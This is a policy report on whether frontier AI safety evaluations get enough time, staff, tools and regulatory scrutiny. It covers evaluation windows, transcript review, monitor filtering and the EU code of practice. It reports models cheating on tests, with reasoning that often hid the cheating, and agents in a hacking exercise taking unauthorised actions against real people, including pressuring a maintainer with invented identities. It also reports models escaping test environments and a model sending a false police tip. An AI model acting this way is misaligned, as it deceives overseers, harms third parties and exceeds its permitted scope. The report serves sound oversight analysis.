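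| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | At most 8 weekdays with the second checkpoint | Any formal assessment; the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Not stated | Verification of the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | A robust time horizon; evidence on whether models are learning to evade monitoring |

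Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which is the clearest example of an evaluation window that was too short. This made the gap visible, whereas a weak result could have reassured readers without good reason.

The evaluation windows published since the GPT-4 and GPT-4o programmes are much shorter, though the earlier figures describe whole programmes. Their length has shown no steady trend since late 2024. METR had less than a week with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Small scaffold improvements had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR then had about a week each for GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three weeks each for o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

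AISI's time to test Anthropic's models fell from eight days (six of them weekdays) with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had about a week with each model. For Opus 4.5, that week included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

GPT-5 has the longest documented evaluation window among the recent models. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August and published when OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR had 20 weekdays from first access to the day before release, but shared its preliminary results on the 17th weekday.

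These figures are not a representative sample, because many developers and evaluators do not publish how long testing took. They suggest that outside testing before release usually lasted between a few days and three weeks and did not reliably get longer as models became more capable. There is too little public information about the second half of 2026 to say whether this has changed.

### A proposed minimum

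*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that describes what external evaluators receive in terms of time, access to the model and information about it. Model access ranges from sending prompts and reading answers (black-box) to examining and changing the model's internal workings (white-box). Information includes the contents of the training data, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards.

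From these dimensions they build three access levels.

| Level | Access and information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without safeguards; basic information | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Adds further training by the evaluator and the probabilities behind the model's answers; more detailed information | At least 20 working days | Significant jumps in capability |
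| AL3 | Adds full access to internal workings; full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

They take the 20 days from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities and rough levels of capability, using existing prompts and public benchmarks. That is too little time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds or rerun tests that went wrong. A longer window allows all of this, as well as more repeats, which make the results more precise. It also gives evaluators time to check a surprisingly high score, which can prevent overestimates.

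Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same, so more days mean more expert hours. If staffing can vary, a company could meet the 20-day minimum by giving access to an organisation with only one person free to use it.

Charnock and colleagues also explain how the dimensions interact. Detailed information is less useful to evaluators who have no time to read it. Access to the probabilities behind a model's answers can partly make up for a short evaluation period, because evaluators then need fewer samples to get a precise estimate. But they do not think one kind of access can fully replace another, because some hidden weaknesses are very hard to find from a model's answers alone.

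Charnock and colleagues give convincing reasons for a longer window, and METR's and Apollo's experiences support them. There is less support for setting the minimum at 20 days. They do not compare what the same team finds after 5, 10, 20 and 40 days, which would show where further time stops being useful. They also give AL1 and AL2 the same minimum, even though they say evaluators usually need more time to make use of deeper access. Twenty days may be more than evaluators need to repeat familiar tests on a minor update, but too little time to develop new ones.

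### Deadlines in drug regulation

The best-known evidence on rushed safety reviews comes from medicine. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which aims to finish them by target dates. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explains that by 2008 the agency had promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs.

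Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether drugs approved just before these deadlines were less safe. They found that the deadlines had concentrated approvals in the preceding weeks. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true difference could be small or very large. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

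The FDA objected that the deadlines were guidelines that managers could miss, and that it could not reproduce the study's numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency's deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, said the differences between the two sets of data were not small. He also said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group was small and probably unusual, since drugs approved early may have been the ones that raised the fewest doubts.

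Carpenter maintained the conclusion in a further analysis with other co-authors, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut into discussion late in the review, which could explain the link. This analysis makes the original finding harder to dismiss as a data error, but difficult drugs may simply have taken until the deadline to review.

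The result concerns decisions made close to a deadline, so it does not show that short reviews are worse than long ones. Even a ten-month review can end in a rush. For AI, the corresponding indicator is how long before a planned launch the important results arrived, and whether anyone could still postpone the launch. METR's preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came five days before publication, and its preliminary results on GPT-5 came six days before release.

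The size of the effect does not carry over to AI evaluation. FDA reviewers examine the results of years of trials and can refuse approval, while external AI evaluators may have a week to run their own tests and usually only advise. AI also lacks the long record of withdrawals and warnings that researchers can compare with review times for drugs. Even with such a record, a simple comparison could mislead. If a company tests its most worrying models the longest, longer testing might go with more incidents because those models were riskier to begin with.

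### What longer testing costs

The FDA's deadlines were meant to speed up reviews. KFF Health News reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, so patients could get new treatments more than a year sooner. A study of later safety problems does not count the people who benefited from faster reviews. Delaying a useful AI model similarly deprives users of its benefits, as well as reducing the developer's revenue.

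According to Charnock and colleagues, a longer evaluation also requires the developer's staff to support and supervise the evaluators for longer, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the tested version no longer represents the released one. Freezing the model for 20 working days would avoid this mismatch, but it would also stop the developer from improving the model, including its safety.

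The harm from delaying an update is clearest when the update is a fix. Suppose attackers get past a deployed model's safeguards ten times a day and the developer has a patch ready. Testing it for 20 working days would take 28 calendar days and allow 280 more successful attacks. A one-day check followed by fuller testing after release would allow about ten, but with a greater risk that the patch introduces a new weakness. The better choice depends on how serious that weakness might be and whether the developer can quickly undo the change. A fixed minimum testing time for every update would rule out the faster option even when it was safer.

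Some long evaluations don't have to delay a release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broader risk assessment exercises, one from February to March 2026 and one from August to October. Such exercises suit questions that pre-release testing cannot answer. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says that checking whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

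An assessment that finishes after release can prevent harm only if the developer can still act on it. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators therefore have to finish any test that could justify withholding them.

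## Were there enough skilled people and working tools?

Extra weeks of access don't help much if the test software is broken or nobody has time to read what the model did. The two problems are linked because many software faults stay hidden until a skilled person looks for them.

### Faults that lower a score

Evaluators need the transcript of an attempt to learn why a model failed. The transcript logs the instructions, the model's comments, each tool call and its result. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, summarises the institute's review of 6,390 transcripts.

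The review covered nine models from two developers, and each model attempted each of 71 hacking tasks ten times. Researchers read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, then used simple programs to count messages, tool calls and specific phrases in all the transcripts. They had another model label each message in a smaller set of transcripts.

The worst fault affected a model that AISI calls B4. In about 30% of its attempts, B4 did little except refuse, usually by typing an apology into the answer-submission tool. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B5, a newer model from the same developer, used a stock refusal phrase in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. B5 still solved 55% of the tasks at least once, tying with the other developer's best model for the top score, but that score may understate its ability.

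Other faults were less obvious. Three older models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the software was designed for one in every message. After each message without one, the software prompted the model to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the record it was working from. Some models gave up and asked the user for help. Two others hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

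AISI did not fix these problems and rerun the tests, so it could not tell how many more tasks the models would have solved without them. It also read the transcripts without a fixed protocol and only spot-checked the labelling model. The study is still good evidence that tests can have serious faults even when their scores look ordinary.

Zhu and colleagues' 2025 audit of agent benchmarks, which found the empty-answer loophole in τ-bench, concluded that defects in tasks and grading can raise or lower an agent's measured performance by as much as 100% in relative terms. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, applying their checklist reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

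### Preventing faults before the main run

AISI had standardised its elicitation experiments three months before it published the transcript study. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist that its science of evaluation team took about two months to introduce.

Testers first decide how they will analyse the results and record a baseline so that they can measure any later gain. They then run a small pilot study, which can expose a broken tool before they pay for thousands of attempts. They fix the most obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the prompting methods that might help. They keep the material they use for tuning separate from the material they use for scoring, and record the changes that did not help so that colleagues don't repeat them.

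AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It gives no scores from before and after it adopted the checklist, so the checklist's own contribution is unknown. AISI also describes elicitation as part science and part craft, so two teams using the same checklist could get different results if one had more experience.

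### Cheating that raises a score

A model can also score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by an unintended route. In AISI's cyber tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers other than the target, and probed the test software for the answer.

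The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating attempts by all five models in the analysis, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. A language model monitor produced these figures by reading each run's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used examples of cheating that people had found to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. For example, if the monitor missed a fifth of the cheating runs and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 14.1% / 0.8, or about 17.6%.

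These are attempts to cheat, and many would have failed. AISI says people also review transcripts for every capability result it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results. In METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, however, a few successful cheats would have added about an hour to the estimated time horizon.

Asking models about their conduct or reading their written reasoning can't replace this checking. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. AISI warns that verification delays its results and that pressure to work fast may keep evaluators from doing enough of it.

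Faults that lower a score and cheating that raises it can be present in the same test:

measured success = true success × (1 − *d*) + *c*

Here *d* is the share of attempts that a fault spoiled, and *c* is the share that earned credit only by cheating. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks, faults spoil 20% of its attempts (*d* = 0.2), and it gets undeserved credit in 8% (*c* = 0.08). Its measured success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.08, or 48%, which is close to the true 50% only because the two errors nearly cancel. If the testers then block the cheating but leave the faults, their estimate becomes less accurate, falling to 40%.

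### When a faulty test becomes dangerous

One of AISI's cyber tasks was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

A more serious case followed within days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the models had open internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused to accept it.

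Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI says this contributed to the misbehaviour but does not fully explain it, since agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct. It also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. No software check would have caught this, so someone needed the time and authority to question an old set-up.

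Outside suppliers can introduce such faults too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three cases of unauthorised access to real computer systems to a mistake in a third party's test environment, which gave models internet access. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four such evaluations, all built by the same partner. Testing before each evaluation whether the environment could reach the internet would have taken far less work than that search.

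### Signs that the staff could do the checking

Headcount reveals little about whether anyone checked the results. The measures below are closer to the work itself.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | What a poor value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts read | Transcripts that people read / all transcripts, with the method of selection | Undetected faults and cheating |
| Failures diagnosed | Failed attempts with a known cause / all failed attempts | Low scores that may not reflect inability |
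| Reruns after fixes | Affected tasks run again / all affected tasks | Scores that still contain known errors |
| Grader agreement | Agreement between the grader and experts on the same answers, beyond chance | Scores that depend on a poor grader |
| Engineer time | Hours spent building, fixing and checking each evaluation | Little chance to find or repair faults |
| Domain experts | Experts per subject, and whether they wrote tasks, graded answers or read transcripts | Mistakes that only a specialist would notice |

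For large evaluations, the share of transcripts that people read will always be small. Many of AISI's 6,390 transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read, so one person would need about 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to read 6,390 transcripts of that length. Software can do a first pass. AISI paid about £300 to scan 90 long transcripts for roughly ten kinds of statement. At that price, scanning all 6,390 would have cost about £21,000, and probably less because successful attempts tended to be shorter.

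CAISI (2025) uses three model reviewers for each transcript. Each reviewer gives its findings a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the tool combines the scores. AISI has released free software for similar work, including Inspect Scout. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains step by step how to use it. The cost of tools is therefore a weak excuse for skipping this work, though someone still has to decide what to scan for and check that the scanner is accurate.

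How evaluators choose transcripts matters as much as how many they read. If they read 100 randomly chosen failed attempts and find no faults, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of faulty attempts. If they read only ten and find no faults, the upper bound is 26%. If they read only the transcripts that a monitor flagged, they can find its false alarms but not what it missed, so they also need a random sample of the unflagged ones.

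Diagnosing failures shows how far off a score could be. Suppose a model succeeds in 300 of 500 attempts, and the evaluators read 50 of the 200 failures at random. They attribute 30 to inability, 12 to refusals, 5 to tool errors and 3 to impossible tasks. This suggests that about 80 of the 200 failures (40%) may have causes other than inability. The measured success rate is 60%, but it could have been as high as 76% if the model would have succeeded in all 80. Fixing the faults and rerunning those tasks would show where in that range the model belongs.

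Agreement with experts can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If experts judge 10 of 200 answers harmful, a useless grader that calls every answer safe agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The useless grader's expected agreement by chance is also 95%, so its kappa is zero. A perfect grader scores 1. Evaluators should report missed harms and false alarms separately, because one may matter far more than the other. They should also compare the experts with each other. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) note that automated and human evaluations can conflict because of differing opinions about a task and its context. If two experts often disagree, a low kappa for the grader may reflect an unclear question.

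Engineer time is the easiest of these figures to misread, since low hours can mean that a team skipped the checks or that it had already built reliable software for its previous evaluation. Hours are most informative when reported with the number of faults found and fixed. The European Union's code of practice has rules on evaluators' qualifications, but even a qualified domain expert, such as a virologist, can't correct the grading without seeing the transcripts.

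### Can the reviewers keep up?

For continuing work such as reviewing incidents and flagged transcripts, the basic measure is the load:

load = cases arriving per week / cases the staff can handle per week

When the load is above 1, the backlog grows without limit.

Suppose a company has five reviewers who each work 40 hours a week and spend an hour on an average case. They can handle 200 cases a week. If 180 arrive that week, the load is 0.9. The company then releases two products and arrivals rise to 230 a week, which raises the load to 1.15 and adds 30 cases a week to the backlog. After six months, 780 cases are waiting, almost four weeks of work for the whole team.

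Hiring a sixth reviewer raises capacity to 240 cases a week and brings the load below 1. But that leaves room for only ten old cases a week, so clearing the backlog would take a year and a half. With eight reviewers, it would take about nine weeks. A team that has fallen behind therefore temporarily needs much more capacity than it would have needed to keep up.

A load below 1 doesn't guarantee a quick review, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. For one reviewer, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

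average wait = average handling time × load / (1 − load)

The table shows the average wait in working time when cases take an hour on average, arrive at random and vary widely in difficulty.

| Load | One reviewer | Five reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 hour | 3 minutes |
| 0.8 | 4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 0.9 | 9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 0.95 | 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

Waits climb steeply as the load approaches 1, so a team that looks fully employed has almost no spare capacity for a bad week. Sharing a queue helps a lot, but only if the reviewers can replace each other. If only one of the five can judge cases involving biology, those cases wait as if the company had a single reviewer. Real incidents also arrive in bursts. After its July incident, AISI had to go through all 122 runs and began auditing past evaluations too, and this extra work could not have been predicted from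 a weekly average.

A company can also keep its load below 1 on paper by raising the threshold for what counts as a case, or by spending ten minutes on each case instead of an hour. Its backlog would look healthy either way. To rule this out, outsiders need to see the age of the oldest open case, the average time per case and any changes to the threshold.

### What a low share of human review can mean

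Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on how the company oversees the AI agents working on its own systems. The details here come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. One system checks actions before agents take them, and in August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The roughly 50 with the highest priority go to people.

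People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Some filtering is unavoidable, because reading all 100,000 at 40 minutes each would occupy nearly 1,700 people full-time. Reading 50 takes about 33 hours, less than one person's working week. The low share could mean that the filter is good and only about 50 transcripts a week deserve attention. It could also mean that Anthropic only has enough reviewers for about 50, and the filter passes on only as many as they can read.

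Outsiders could tell these explanations apart by seeing what happens when the number of flags changes. If flags double and people still receive 50, staffing probably sets the limit. If they receive about 100 instead, the cut-off probably depends on how serious the cases are. If the least serious of the 50 regularly turns out to be a real incident, there are probably more real incidents just below the cut-off.

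The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of what the filter held back, but the sample has to be large. If they read 300 of the other 99,950 transcripts and found nothing serious, then by the rule of three up to 1% could still be serious, or about 1,000 a week. To show that the filter holds back no more than 50 serious cases a week, they would need to read about 6,000 transcripts and find nothing serious. They could spread that reading over several months if the filter and the agents stayed much the same.

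Anthropic has published accuracy figures for a different filter, which checks for misuse by customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts Claude after each reply to judge whether the conversation is potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also falsely flagged 1% of the rest. Because the stronger classifier is the benchmark, these figures don't count harm that both systems missed.

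A false-alarm rate of 1% creates a lot of work when harm is rare. Suppose 100 in a million conversations are harmful. The filter catches 78 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers would have to read about 130 conversations for each harmful one they found. A company with few reviewers therefore depends almost entirely on how the filter's priority score ranks the flagged conversations.

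Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the new system has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The tool was the limiting resource in that case, because hiring more people to read the older systems' flags would probably not have exposed misuse that those systems had not flagged.

### How long did a failure go unnoticed?

Detection delay, the time between a harmful event and its discovery, is an outcome that can indicate whether an ongoing safety process has enough skilled people and working tools. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic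 told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Fortune gives no date for the discovery, so discovering the tip could have taken much less than 81 days.

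The case shows that Anthropic's process, from first flag to final notification, let a false statement to the police stand for more than eleven weeks, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had too few reviewers. More reviewers would have helped only if the transcript had been waiting in their queue. Anthropic's monitors may not have covered that kind of run, or they may have ranked the transcript too low for anyone to open it. Someone may also have found it early and then waited for a wider investigation to finish, since Anthropic disclosed the case alongside others and briefed the White House on those involving US government agencies.

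Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a few more dates.

| Interval | What a long one suggests |
|---|---|
| From the event to the first automated flag | A gap in monitoring |
| From the flag to a person opening the case | Too few reviewers, or poor ranking |
| From opening the case to confirming an incident | Too little expertise, or a difficult case |
| From confirmation to telling those affected | Slow approval, or a deliberate wait |

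By contrast, AISI had enough people to respond to its incident but lacked a tool to detect it sooner. Its agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and on the morning of the 28th the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had shut everything down within an hour of the alert. The misbehaviour had gone unnoticed for up to three days because AISI had no monitor watching the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding one.

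The comparison is not quite fair to Anthropic, because traffic through Tor is far more conspicuous than a form on a public website. Detection delays can also be measured only for incidents that someone has found. A company that never searches its old transcripts can therefore report a short average delay. If it starts searching, it will find incidents from months ago, and its average will rise even though its detection has improved. Delays are comparable only between companies that also disclose how far back they searched and which systems they covered.

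## What do regulators, auditors and outside raters ask about resources?

Outsiders see a company's internal figures, such as detection delays or the share of transcripts that people read, only if the company publishes them or someone has the power to demand them. The European Union has had that power over developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can do this and what resources their evaluators need.

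### What the EU's code asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers resources in its safety and security chapter. Measure 8.2 makes a company's management responsible for overseeing how much staff, money, information and compute go to the people who manage systemic risk. The resources have to be "appropriate" for the risks, but the measure gives no amounts.

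Appendix 3.4 is more specific about the teams that run evaluations.

| Resource | What the developer should provide |
|---|---|
| People | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' relevant work |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; for most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is appropriate |
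| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs |
| Engineering | Enough to inspect results and fix bugs or refusals that could lower scores |
| Access | Where appropriate, the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | Model specifications, relevant training data and earlier test results |

The engineering row covers the faults that AISI found when it read its own transcripts. For the time row, the code gives 20 days only as an example and ties the right length to the risk and the novelty of the method, so a developer could argue that five days were enough to repeat a familiar test. The quick automated checks that developers run between full assessments don't have to meet these standards.

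Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools or training the model further. At a minimum, elicitation has to match what the relevant attackers could do and how the developers expect customers to use the model. This is the attacker-based standard from the first section, but the appendix doesn't specify what resources the attackers have.

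The chapter does specify one attacker's resources, in its rules on protecting models from theft. Developers should plan for a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If "several" means three, the attack takes about 630 person-days, and an evaluation team would need more than 30 people to match that in 20 business days. At AISI's average of $10 per long cyber run, €1 million would pay for about 100,000 runs. Developers don't have to assume this attacker when they test for misuse, but a similar definition would let an outsider check whether the testers' resources matched the attacker's.

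Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as internal teams. A developer can go without external evaluators if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer can rely on an external evaluator's own assurance about staffing, without anyone else checking it.

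Measure 7.3 lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, see some of this. For each model, the developer has to send a report that describes how testers elicited the model's abilities and what access and other resources each evaluation team had. The report also has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Even if all five look fine, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of faulty runs is 45%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 60 samples without faults.

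The report is due when the model goes on sale, and the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days. The Office may therefore learn only after the release that testers had too little time. The public may never learn this, because the summaries that developers publish need only describe the results and safeguards in general terms.

Developers also have to update the report if a change such as an increase in test-time compute materially alters what the model can do. This rule is sensible because larger budgets have substantially raised scores on cyber tasks. A report based on 2.5 million tokens per attempt could be out of date as soon as customers start using 50 million.

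For incident review, the code calls for resources that fit the severity of the incident and the model's part in it. It also sets reporting deadlines, which indirectly test whether the team can keep up. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines start when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a company with poor monitoring can meet them months after the incident. However, each report must give the incident's start date, so the AI Office can estimate how long it went unnoticed.

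### What is binding, and what the AI Office has done

The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as adequate for this purpose and lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

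Companies therefore have no legal duty to give evaluators 20 days. A signatory that gives them five days would have to be ready to explain why that was adequate, and a company outside the code would have to persuade the AI Office that its own approach meets the Act. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

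Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce risk. It can also have a model withdrawn, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of global annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step.

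The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some of the leading developers were asked how much access they give external evaluators and how they respond to outside safety recommendations. The published accounts of these requests do not mention time, staff or compute.

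Later requests were about incidents in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents.

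*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. On 6 December, the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the models escaped during testing. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act may do little when a test causes harm because nobody had time to check its set-up.

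So far, the AI Office has mostly relied on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers object to this and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including those about compute use and evaluation results. The Act already lets the AI Office run its own evaluations when the information it has gathered is insufficient, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* With enough staff, compute and tools, the Office could, for example, rerun a sample of a developer's tests with ten times the tokens to see whether the scores rise.

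### Does the code ask for too much?

Industry groups opposed several of these provisions while the code was being drafted. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a document in the German parliament's lobby register, makes one of the most direct objections. It argues that giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access and sufficient time, engineering support and compute would "go far beyond the still-evolving norms" of the industry. At the time, companies gave selected testers access under strict conditions, sometimes only after release. The document is unsigned, so it is hard to tell how many companies shared its views.

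That was a fair description of the norms when the second draft came out in December 2024, three months after METR's short and inconclusive test of OpenAI's o1-preview. But that test is also the best argument for the provisions, because a rule that only repeats usual practice will not help if usual practice leaves a capable evaluator unable to answer the main question.

The document suggests relying more on methods that work after release, such as outside research and rewards for people who report flaws. These can bring in far more testers than any single evaluation and require few of the developer's resources before launch. But they may reveal a flaw too late to help if people have already downloaded the model's weights.

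The document is more persuasive when it argues that making developers commit a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation. A company that built a tool to read transcripts would need fewer hours for the same checking, but it would have to find its engineers other work to fill the required hours or break the rule. Measure 8.2 and Appendix 3.4 of the final code contain no such percentage.

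Companies also worried that compliance would take people away from safety work. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another submission in the register, warns that complex provisions would "draw upon finite risk management resources" without clear benefit. The concern is reasonable, since the specialists who can describe an evaluation to a regulator are often those who run it. The drafters seem to have partly addressed it. The unsigned document objected to assessing safety frameworks every six months, and the final code normally requires this once a year.

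Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged even the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for large companies. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the simplifications in the final version but still warned of difficult risk testing and a lot of bureaucracy in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025).

The code kept the duties on time, compute and engineering support but left the amounts open. This avoids fixing a bad number, but it leaves the AI Office to decide in each case what "adequate" means. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". A developer that wants to do the minimum will probably choose the least demanding reading until the AI Office rejects it.

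### How US prosecutors judge a compliance programme

The US Justice Department has long faced a similar problem with corporate crime. When a company's employees break the law, prosecutors assess its compliance programme, the staff and procedures meant to prevent and detect such conduct. Their assessment can affect whether they charge the company, how large a penalty they seek and whether they require outside monitoring.

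Under the department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (updated in September 2024), prosecutors ask three main questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. On resources, they ask whether there are enough staff to audit, document, analyse and act on the results of compliance work. They also ask whether the company has turned down requests for resources, and on what grounds.

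Since the 2024 update, prosecutors also ask whether the technology and resources a company uses to find market opportunities are out of proportion to those it uses to detect and reduce risks. A bank would have trouble defending its program on this point if it analysed customers' behaviour with advanced software but had its compliance staff search spreadsheets by hand.

Both ideas would apply easily to AI companies. An auditor could compare how long evaluators and product teams wait for computing time, or check whether both can use the company's best internal models and coding tools. The auditor could also ask to see every request for compute, staff or extra testing days that managers refused in the past year. A refused request is unusually good evidence because it shows that, before anyone knew the outcome, someone who knew the work thought it needed more resources.

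A company that has refused no requests for resources may still have a shortage, since staff who expect a refusal often stop asking. Comparing the evaluation team with the commercial side also shows the company's priorities more than whether the evaluation team has enough. A product team may need a thousand times as much compute as an evaluation team, and equal waiting times don't show that either has enough.

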